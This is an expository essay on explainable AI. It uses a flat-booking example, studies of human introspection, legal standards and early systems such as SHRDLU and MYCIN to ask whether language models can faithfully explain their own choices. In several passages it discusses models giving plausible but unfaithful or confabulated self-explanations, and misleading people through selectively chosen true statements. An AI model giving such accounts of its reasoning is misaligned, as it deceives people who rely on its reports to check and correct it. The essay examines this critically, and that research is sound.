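# Can a machine learning system explain how it handled a request as a person would?

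## What does it mean for a system to explain its handling of a request as a person would?

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many such systems now respond to requests in ordinary language by answering questions, comparing products, writing code and making bookings. A person who does this kind of work can usually explain afterwards how they understood the request, what they did and why, and what they left out or are unsure of. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machines intelligible to people, have worked for decades on getting machines to do the same. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed the problem because they can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything on demand, but that explanation may not be true.

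Consider the request "Choose the better of these two flats for me and book a viewing." The client has attached two listings, one in Mill Lane and one in Station Road. A competent human assistant might report back like this:

> You'd told me you work from home most days, so I took "better" to mean better to live in, at a rent you can afford. I read both listings, looked up the streets on a map and booked you in at Mill Lane for six on Thursday. I chose Mill Lane because it's quieter. Station Road is £60 a month cheaper, but the bedroom backs on to the railway. I haven't seen either flat, and neither listing gives the heating costs, so you may want to ask about them.

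The client can check some of the report's four parts more easily than others. If the assistant misunderstood "better" when the client meant "cheaper", the client will notice at once and correct it. The client can check the letting agent's diary to see whether anyone booked a viewing. The gaps are harder to check, though a second look at the listings will reveal some of what the assistant missed. The client has little evidence for the reason except the assistant's word.

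Research on explanation has concentrated on that last part. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of findings on explanation from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. This definition excludes reports of what happened or of what a remark meant, so an account in the full sense covers more than an explanation in Miller's sense.

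Miller's review also describes what people expect of an answer. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative, so "it has two bedrooms" is no answer if Station Road also has two. They expect to hear one or two causes out of a very long list, and they expect the speaker to take into account what the listener already believes. The assistant's "because it's quieter" meets all these expectations, but it would fail if the client had meant to ask why the assistant booked Thursday instead of Saturday.

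### How a language model gets from a request to a reply

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first cuts the request and the two listings into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model, a neural network, passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. If the railway behind Station Road affects the choice, it does so through the activations, but there are many thousands of them and they have no labels. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token. To book the viewing, the model writes a command in an agreed format, which other software carries out.

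Training determines the arithmetic a model performs. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a desired behaviour, such as helpful replies to requests. Often, people also rate the model's replies, and developers train it to produce more of the kind they rate highly.

Many models also write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a child's sum in which John has five apples and gives two to Jane. The model writes down the starting number and the subtraction before the answer, "three". In the example of the flats, a model might set out both rents, note the railway and settle on Mill Lane. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the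 next, so the chain of thought can affect the choice. But it may have no effect if the activations already favoured Mill Lane before the comparison began.

Now suppose the client asks, "Why Mill Lane?" The model writes its answer by the same procedure it uses for everything else. This answer is a self-explanation, an explanation of a model's behaviour written by the same model. Agarwal and colleagues count the chain of thought as one form of it. In other forms, the model picks out the words in the input that mattered most, or names a change that would have reversed the decision ("without the railway, I would have chosen Station Road"). The model may still have access to traces of the computation behind the choice while it writes the explanation. But the procedure doesn't require it to use them, and it could produce an equally fluent reply by making a good guess at what a sensible assistant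 would say.

### Faithful, plausible and confabulated explanations

A system might explain the same booking by saying "I chose Mill Lane because it is quieter and you work from home" or "I chose Mill Lane because it is closer to the shops and you don't have a car." Suppose all of these facts are true, so that both explanations are sensible and relevant. If the request is rerun with the railway deleted from the listing and the system switches to Station Road, but moving the shops makes no difference, then only the explanation about quiet matches what produced the choice. Both explanations could also have been wrong, for example if the system simply favoured whichever listing came first in the message.

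Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. They argue that human judges should have no part in assessing faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. The judges' ratings measure plausibility. So the client can't tell whether either of the two sentences about the flats is faithful by rereading them. Only a test on the system itself could show that.

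This matters little for a flat viewing, but the stakes can be higher. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the doctor, but the prediction is actually based on the day of the week of the appointment. Both cases are invented, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

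Agarwal and colleagues also argue that language models will tend to give plausible explanations by default. The models learn from human writing, so their explanations resemble human ones, and raters who reward coherent answers are in effect rewarding plausibility. They offer this as a hypothesis about training, without an experiment to support it. The hypothesis fits how the models work, because raters see the reply but not the activations, so the model isn't penalized for an explanation that reads well but is wrong about the activations.

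Explanations probably shouldn't be expected to be completely faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that every method will have inputs for which the explanation won't match the process. They suggest that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. A human assistant's "because it's quieter" is also an approximation. Nobody has settled how to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem of validation, since researchers have to rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

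The word "faithful" has a second use that causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that research on hallucination, in which language models state false or unsupported things, often calls an output faithful when it agrees with what the user supplied. A reply that misquotes the rent at Station Road is unfaithful in that sense, though it could still be faithful about why the system chose Mill Lane.

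Confabulation is making up a sincere-sounding reason afterwards without knowing the real cause, whereas a liar knows the real cause and hides it. People confabulate too, so the human assistant's explanations are not guaranteed to be true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. A person who confabulates is honest but untruthful. It is hard to say what would count as a language model's belief about its own choice, which is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer to hold machines to truth. A confabulated reason can also be right by luck. A system that says it picked every flat because it was quiet will sometimes be correct, so a single correct explanation is weak evidence that the system has any knowledge of its own workings.

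### Causes, purposes and justifications

So far "why" has meant "what produced the choice", but it can mean other things. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) argues that when a social robot (a machine that moves and works among people) acts, bystanders may want to know how it came to act, what goal it was pursuing, and which social norms it was considering. A causal explanation says what tipped the choice, here the railway in the listing. A purposive explanation says what the action was for, here to get the client in on Thursday, before the weekend crowd. A justification says why the action was acceptable, here because the client had asked for a booking and a viewing costs nothing to cancel.

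These explanations go wrong in different ways. The causal explanation is false if the railway made no difference. The purposive one creates expectations because, as Arnold and colleagues observe, people use a stated goal to predict what the system will do elsewhere. A client who hears "so that you can work in peace" will expect a quiet flat next time too. Miller defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. There may be excellent arguments for Mill Lane even if the system picked it because it came first in the message. *Truthful AI* similarly distinguishes a rationalising explanation of a statement, which shows why the claim is reasonable to believe, from a process explanation, which shows how the system came to make it.

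Arnold and colleagues therefore insist that "explanations are not justifications", even when an explanation has to mention norms. They want the robot to report accurately the norms that guided it, not to defend its decision. Citing a norm that played no part in the decision becomes "crass and manipulative". They propose building robots that store their goals and rules explicitly, so that an explanation can draw on them directly. A language model choosing between two flats computes its choice from activations, with no explicit list of goals and rules for an explanation to draw on.

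People mix the three in ordinary talk. In saying "I went for Mill Lane because it's quieter," the assistant names the deciding factor, implies what the flat is for, and presents the decision as reasonable. Miller's review contains several schemes for sorting such answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separates "how come?" from "what for?" For example, planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. The psychologist Bertram Malle finds that people explain deliberate acts by the actor's beliefs and desires, by the background to those beliefs and desires, or by whatever made the act possible. They cite plain causes only for what was unintended. Given the choice, people often prefer an answer about function to one about mechanism, according to studies reviewed in *Explanation and inference*.

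If a listener accepts any of these as an answer to "why?", a system can answer without giving the cause, and there is an incentive to do so. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments with 3,596 participants in which a robot did something that observers disapproved of. Justifications reduced the disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than bare explanations did. The outcome was trust, which a justification can win whether or not it had any part in the decision.

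Someone could also make the opposite mistake and treat a causal account as a statement of reasons. *Levels and kinds of explanation*, which deals with neuropsychiatry, argues that "Why did this person do that?" asks for a different kind of answer from a causal one, not a causal answer at a higher level. On that view, even a perfect trace of the activations would not tell the client why the system chose Mill Lane in the sense that the assistant's explanation did. The distinction alone does not settle whether a language model has reasons of that personal kind.

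### What "comparable to a human" can mean

A system's account could be comparable to the assistant's in form, accuracy or usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues cite similar minimum requirements from Liao and Vaughan, two researchers on AI transparency: an explanation should be relatively faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for what that person is trying to do. An explanation can meet one of these requirements and miss the others.

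Form is the easiest part for a language model to get right. The sentence about the shops has the right form but is false. A true explanation can also take a form that doesn't suit the listener. A model asked for the value of 5! may have memorised the answer, 120, and the faithful explanation would then be that it recalled the number. Agarwal and colleagues note that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 is more useful to a student learning factorials, whether or not the model multiplied anything.

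An explanation can be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation when the decision is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every explanation it gives is false.

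People disagree about how much that matters. Miller allows that when the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation might in some cases matter more than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) replies, in effect, that pursuing plausibility is an ethical matter, since people use explanations to learn, check, teach and assign blame as well as to persuade. In the case of the flats, the second position seems stronger. A client who wants to correct the system's idea of "better" before the next request needs to know the reason the system actually used, and a persuasive substitute will lead the client to correct the wrong thing.

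Evans and colleagues argue in *Truthful AI* that the quality of an explanation depends on its audience, which makes a single standard hard to set. An explanation that satisfies an AI scientist may be useless to a layperson, whereas people largely agree on how to judge whether a statement is true, whoever hears it. Evans and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about firm rules for truthful systems than for explainable ones. They say in a footnote that they will not defend this claim, so it is an informed opinion, though a reasonable one. The client wants to hear about the railway, while an engineer looking for a fault wants to know whether swapping the order of the listings changes the result. An explanation that suits one would serve the other poorly, although a false statement would be false in both.

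But a true account is not always a good one. Evans and colleagues point out in the same work that a system could mislead through a biased selection of true statements. For example, an assistant could, without saying anything false, praise the quiet of Mill Lane and never mention the £60.

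## How well do people explain their own decisions?

The human assistant said they chose Mill Lane because it's quieter, and the client had little evidence for this beyond the assistant's word. Psychologists can check such claims by arranging for something to influence a choice, asking people why they chose as they did, and seeing whether they mention the influence.

### Reasons that were not the causes

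In a consumer survey reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In another survey, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end.

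In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cues doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, since about half of the target answers would have come up without any cue. The experiment shows that the students as a group missed a real influence, but not which of them were mistaken.

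Nisbett and Wilson also retell an experiment that the psychologist Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. They told Maier that the idea had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left to try. Slightly under a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. They all credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

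Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing their own thinking. These explanations will be right if the real cause is noticeable and is something people expect to matter. In one study that supports this particularly well, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so the mistaken reports probably came from a theory about stories that both groups shared.

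These results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking study proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection (observing one's own mind) should be able to reveal in that case.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials,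 or 13%. Including everything participants reported later, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. Participants were no better at spotting swaps between very different faces than between similar ones.

Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were afraid to say so. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) later connected this "choice blindness" with Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists had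 cited heavily without building a research programme on it.

The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made. The 2005 paper raises the suspicion that people make up their reasons for real choices too, but does not endorse it. However, some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as praising a smile while holding a photograph of the solemn woman, so at least in those cases some of the original reason had survived.

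### When people get it right

A study much closer to the example of the flats gives a more favourable picture. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between two imaginary homes to rent, 100 times over. A table described each home by nine attributes, including its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best fitted the 100 choices. In the standard model, a person gives home A the value

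$$V(A) = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_9a_9$$

where $a_1$ is home A's score on the first attribute and $w_1$ is the weight that the person puts on it, and so on. The person then favours whichever home has the higher value. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common short cuts, such as going by one attribute and ignoring the rest. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier experiments had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own minds.

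The reported weights matched the fitted ones closely. Their average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. For choices between real films, it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were worse at describing their method. In the studies of homes, just over a third correctly identified which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, about twice as many as would have by guessing.

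To test whether participants were only making sensible guesses about themselves, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to estimate that person's weights accurately. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Nisbett and Wilson's theory does not predict this gap, since it holds that people judge themselves as an outsider would. The results also surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and nobody guessed higher than 0.80.

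The gap doesn't prove that people observe their own decision-making directly, because they might remember earlier choices that the observer never saw, though people with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate. The conditions were also favourable, because the table listed every attribute and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Even so, individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance.

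The participants also described a policy they had followed over 100 choices, whereas the client wants to know about a single choice. People may know that they care most about quiet and still take a particular flat because of where it appeared on the screen. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the two homes, so a habit of choosing by position wouldn't have shown up as a weight on any attribute. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) later tried a similar approach on language models.

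People may know less about how they choose food. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) compared the attribute that people ranked as most important with the one that best accounted for their choices, and found a match for only 12.9% of 471 participants. With nine attributes, random guessing would match about 11% of the time. But Farber had only 27 choices from each person, and Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed a large number to measure anyone's weights accurately, so some of the mismatch may be measurement error.

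Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people do well in some of these experiments and badly in others because of what they were paying attention to at the time. People can report what they were attending to because it was in short-term memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at any moment. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, and false reports come from these inferences. On this view, shoppers who paid no attention to the position of the stockings had no memory of it to report.

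Thinking aloud is more reliable than answering questions afterwards, because people who say what is already on their mind don't need to infer anything. Ericsson and Simon argue that thinking aloud doesn't change people's thinking unless the instructions make them attend to something they would otherwise ignore. The details of a single decision fade afterwards. Steps that a person has practised many times become automatic and leave little to report, and a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" requires the person to construct a summary. Specific detail makes a report more credible. Someone who names the parts they broke a problem into probably remembers them if the parts fit the way the solution went, while someone who merely agrees that they broke it into parts may be guessing.

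Morris and colleagues asked the kind of general, after-the-fact question that Ericsson and Simon distrust, and got good answers. Their participants had been attending to the attributes all along, so this result conflicts with Ericsson and Simon's view less than it seems to. Both sides expect people to explain their decisions well when they noticed the cause, and badly when they didn't. They disagree about whether an accurate report comes from memory or from a good theory, and the comparison with observers suggests that memory, or something like it, plays some part.

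An assistant who mutters "railway, no good for working at home" while reading the listings can probably say truthfully why they picked Mill Lane, but is unlikely to know how the order of the listings affected the choice. If the client waits a month to ask, and the assistant has looked at a dozen more flats by then, the assistant will probably work out a reason instead of remembering one.

### Why a true explanation is usually incomplete

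Even an accurate assistant would not tell the client everything. Miller's review found that people expect a short answer fitted to the question and the listener, and those expectations determine what the assistant leaves out.

The railway explains why the assistant chose Mill Lane over Station Road, but not why the assistant booked a viewing instead of waiting for more listings. The client's deadline might explain that.

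Naming a single cause can also mislead. "Because it's quieter" is a complete account of what the assistant weighed if it chose on noise alone, as many people in the rental study chose on one attribute. But if the assistant gave the rent nearly as much weight, that explanation leaves out how close the decision was. A client who knew it was close might ask Station Road's landlord about double glazing.

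The assistant doesn't need to tell the client what the client already knows, such as that trains are noisy or that the client works from home. The client's partner might need to be told about working from home to understand the explanation. But an explanation that fits what the listener already believes is also hard to doubt. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people tend to report whatever cause seems plausible, then people's mistakes about their own reasons will usually sound reasonable to anyone who shares their assumptions.

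### The standard that law sets for people

Courts and regulators have to use human explanations despite these faults. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examines when US law requires people to explain their decisions. The rules vary a great deal. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Society generally asks for an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, knowing about a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. The required content varies much less. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions about how particular factors affected the outcome.

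| Question for the decision-maker | The same question about the flats |
|---|---|
| What were the main factors? | Did noise, rent or location count most? |
| Would changing one factor have changed the decision? | Would you have picked Station Road if there were no railway? |
| Why did similar cases come out differently, or different cases the same? | You chose a flat on a main road last month, so why does noise matter now? |

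Doshi-Velez and colleagues translate these questions into two technical properties. A local explanation identifies the factors that mattered in one decision, and an investigator can look for them by varying the inputs and watching the result. Counterfactual faithfulness means that the explanation remains accurate when those factors change. If a bank's system refuses a loan and the explanation is low income, a similar applicant with a higher income should get the loan.

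They also propose treating the explanation system as separate from the AI system. Suppose the AI system takes an input $x$ and produces a decision $\hat{y}$. The explanation system supplies a simple rule, such as "choose the flat that isn't by the railway", which takes the same input and predicts a decision $\tilde{y}$. The explanation is locally faithful if $\tilde{y} = \hat{y}$ for the original input and for small changes to it. The rule doesn't have to work for very different inputs, such as houseboats. An investigator can count how often the rule and the AI system agree without looking inside the AI system, so the company can keep its design secret.

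This test is weaker than the one Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation requires. Two systems could make the same choices under every small change an investigator tries and still reach them through different processes. This may not matter to a court that only wants to know whether a bank took race into account, but an engineer trying to predict what the system will do with a very different request would need to know more.

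The same work compares people with machines and favours neither. People can usually explain a decision afterwards without having planned to, but they may be inaccurate or give in to social pressure. A machine can store exactly what it did and repeat it on demand, if its designers built it to. In 2017, designers also had to decide in advance which terms the explanation would use. A system that works on pixels has no built-in concept of age or gender, and if a court asked about a factor that nobody had foreseen, the designers might need new data to answer.

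Language models have changed that comparison. They can discuss railway noise, or almost anything else, without anyone listing the term beforehand, so, like people, they can answer unexpected questions, though they can get the answers wrong. The claim that machines feel no social pressure also looks weaker, because developers train these models to give replies that people rate highly. And since a model may pick different words each time, a developer who wants to repeat a decision exactly must control how it picks them as well as store the request.

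In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI systems, for the time being, to a similar standard to people, so that a system should be able to explain its decision wherever the law would require a person to. A lower standard would let people escape scrutiny by handing decisions to machines. A higher one would add costs that small companies might struggle to bear, and could push developers towards worse systems that are easier to explain. It would also require explanations of little value, such as why a toaster stopped when it did. They expected the balance to shift as technology changed, and the law has also changed since then.

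### Should machines have to do better?

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, doubted that explanations were worth so much effort. In a 2017 talk reported in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he said that people make a decision first and produce an explanation when asked, and that it "may not be the true explanation". He suggested that developers might end up doing the same with machines, by training one system to answer and another to explain the answer. He thought examining outputs was more useful. A bank may tell a rejected applicant that they lacked collateral when the real reason was their skin colour. The applicant can't tell from one explanation, but a pattern across many decisions could reveal the bias.

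Norvig's description of people is too sweeping, because it fits the stockings study much better than it fits the rental study. His proposal for finding bias is good, but it requires examining many decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that such evidence can't establish who was to blame in a particular case. It also wouldn't help a client whose assistant misunderstood "better" and booked the wrong viewing.

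The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that, because people explain their own decisions poorly, it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than people can offer. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that people always know why they acted, but it is weaker against someone who asks more of machines because they can be tested more thoroughly. Nobody can make the assistant choose again with the railway removed and no memory of the first choice, but a developer can run this test on software as often as they like. Software errors can also do more harm, because one model may make the same mistake for thousands of clients. A reasonable compromise would be to ask people and machines the same questions but check the machine's answers more strictly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues leave room for this when they say that society may later want a different standard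 for AI.

In one survey, members of the public expected humans and AI systems alike to justify their part in bail decisions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 people each, using real cases from Florida in which a program called COMPAS had scored defendants' risk of reoffending. Participants considered cases in which a human or an AI system either advised on bail or decided it, and judged several kinds of responsibility, including whether the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself. They blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree, but gave humans more of the responsibility for carrying out the task and overseeing it. However, a justification need not reveal what actually led to a decision.

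## How did earlier systems explain what they had done?

By 1971 a computer program could correctly answer "Why did you do that?" Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had built SHRDLU, which took typed English instructions and used a simulated robot hand to move toy blocks around a table on a screen.

### Reading back the goals

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) includes a long conversation with SHRDLU. The user tells it to stack up two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. Later the user asks when it picked up the green pyramid, and it replies that it did so while building the stack. The user then asks why, and asks again after each answer. SHRDLU replies that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, got rid of it to clear the top of the red cube, cleared the cube to put it on a large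 green one, and did that to build the stack. When the user asks why it built the stack, it answers "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU had a small program for each kind of action, and these programs could call one another. The program for stacking called the one for putting one block on another. The hand couldn't grasp the red cube while a pyramid was on it, so another program cleared the cube by calling one to get rid of the pyramid. Whenever one of the larger steps ran, SHRDLU stored when it started, when it finished and which step had called it. These entries formed a tree with the user's request at the top. To answer "why?", SHRDLU found the action's entry and described the one above it. To answer "how?", it described the entries below. It used a template for each kind of action to turn the entries into English.

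These explanations were faithful because the step that SHRDLU gave as the reason for an action was the step that had caused it. They also gave the action's purpose, since in a program organised by goals the cause and the purpose are the same entry in the tree. SHRDLU could not explain an action that had no entry. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it replied that it couldn't explain a non-existent event. In the choice blindness experiment, by contrast, most of the people who received the wrong photograph explained a choice they had not made.

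SHRDLU could also report how it had understood a request. If the user wrote "it", SHRDLU sometimes printed which block it took the word to mean. If "on top of" could mean either directly on the surface or anywhere above, it asked which the user meant. It was worse at explaining failure. When a user told it to stack two pyramids, it tried, failed and printed only that it couldn't.

SHRDLU's tree didn't include all the reasons for its actions. For example, the program for getting rid of an object tried the table first and other places only if that failed. Winograd wrote it that way because the table was the easiest place, but the tree didn't record that reason. For the most basic actions, SHRDLU replied that it couldn't analyse how it had done them. Winograd hoped a later version would be able to examine its own programs and describe them in English.

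### WHY and HOW in medicine

MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, applied a similar idea to a more important problem, advising doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. It used if-then rules that the researchers had collected from medical experts. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could achieve it, and then to the facts those rules needed. If it couldn't work out a fact, it asked the doctor.

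MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of the system's developers, added a command that displayed the LISP programming code for the rule behind the current question. The team realised that an English version would help doctors too. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, which a doctor could repeat to move up to each higher goal, and added HOW to move back down.

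*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows both commands in use. MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The reply is that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. MYCIN then lists what it has already established about the organism, including its shape and its reaction to a standard stain, and gives the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 would be definite) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The doctor types WHY again and learns that the category will help to identify the organism. When the doctor uses HOW to find out where the stain result came from, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the earlier question.

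Like SHRDLU, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried under each one. The tree also recorded whether a rule had failed and why, so a doctor could ask why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion. The rules combined parts from a library of only 60, each with a template for translating it into English. The explanation was faithful because MYCIN printed the same rule it had used.

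Both systems depended on a narrow subject. SHRDLU could not interpret the word "steeple" until the user defined it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. MYCIN's developers relied on the limited vocabulary of infectious disease to let doctors type questions in ordinary English. Even so, MYCIN handled each question separately from earlier ones, and a simple question could mean four or five things depending on what the doctor already knew. A system built this way could have chosen between Mill Lane and Station Road only if somebody had first written rules about rent, railways and working from home.

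### The reasons behind the rules

MYCIN's explanations were much less useful to students than its developers had expected. When William Clancey tried to build a teaching program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules, he found that they left out much of what a student needed to know. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A doctor who asked about it would see the rule but not the reason for it. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the drug tends to collect in developing bones and blacken the permanent teeth. MYCIN didn't need this information to apply the rule, so nobody had put it in.

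The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order they had been entered. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was 543. That explanation would be completely faithful, but it wouldn't help a student who wanted to learn how a doctor thinks. In other cases the order did have a medical purpose, but only the person who wrote the rule knew it.

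Swartout (1981) generalized the criticism in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*. Translating a program's code or a trace of its steps into English can explain what the program did, but it can't show that this was "a reasonable thing to be doing" unless a programmer has written that answer in advance. In the terms used earlier, MYCIN could give a cause but not a justification. *XPLAIN* describes a system meant to fill this gap by helping to create the consulting program as well as explain it. The system started from an explicit model of the medical knowledge and recorded the decisions made in writing the program, so its explanations could include the reasons for a rule. This extended the same method to how the program was written, but somebody still had to write down the medical knowledge.

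MYCIN could not say why its rules were correct, but Clancey reports that doctors very often couldn't justify the rules they followed either, or did so slowly and tentatively enough that they clearly hadn't been consciously following the justification. A doctor could, however, look up tetracycline and find the reason for a rule about it, while MYCIN could only give explanations its developers had already supplied.

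### What neural networks took away

A neural network has no equivalent of SHRDLU's tree. Its developers don't write a step called "clear the cube" or a rule called 543, so a record of its computation would only be a list of unlabelled activations. Developers could still use simpler models that people can read, and MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports that these sometimes match neural networks on tables of statistics. But for images and ordinary text, developers who wanted the best results had to accept a system they couldn't read.

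Researchers responded by measuring which parts of the input mattered. An importance score estimates how much one part, such as a word, contributed to the output. One simple way to calculate it is to delete the word and run the network again:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's score for Mill Lane given the full listings, $f(x_{-i})$ is the score with word $i$ removed, and $s_i$ is the importance of that word. If deleting "railway" from the other listing lowered Mill Lane's score from 0.8 to 0.5, the importance of "railway" would be 0.3. A heat map shows scores like these as colours, usually on a picture, so that the areas that mattered most stand out.

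Researchers can calculate such scores for many kinds of network, and the scores give some accurate information about what influenced the output. But a client who got back two listings with "railway" in bright red would not recognise this as an account of what the assistant had done. The client would have to guess whether the system treated the railway as a source of noise or as something else, what it took "better" to mean, and whether it booked a viewing.

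Even specialists can misread explanations of a model. MIT Technology Review describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that chart which features most influence a model's predictions, in this case a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census. The professionals sometimes spotted missing data with the help of the charts, but they often misread the charts and trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered them to show explanations that made no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion. Harmanpreet Kaur, one of the researchers, was surprised that people made up stories to explain away oddities in the data. The study shows that readers may invent reasons when an explanation leaves them out, but it doesn't show how people would read a heat map of a single decision, because the charts gave an overview of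 a whole model.

### Learning to sound like a player

Upol Ehsan, a researcher at Georgia Tech, once rode in a self-driving car with a screen that coloured hazards orange and red and safe areas blue. The display was meant to reassure passengers, but he found it strange and wondered what it would be like if the car could explain itself. He and his colleagues later developed rationale generation, which produces a sentence that a person might have said if they had taken the same action as the system.

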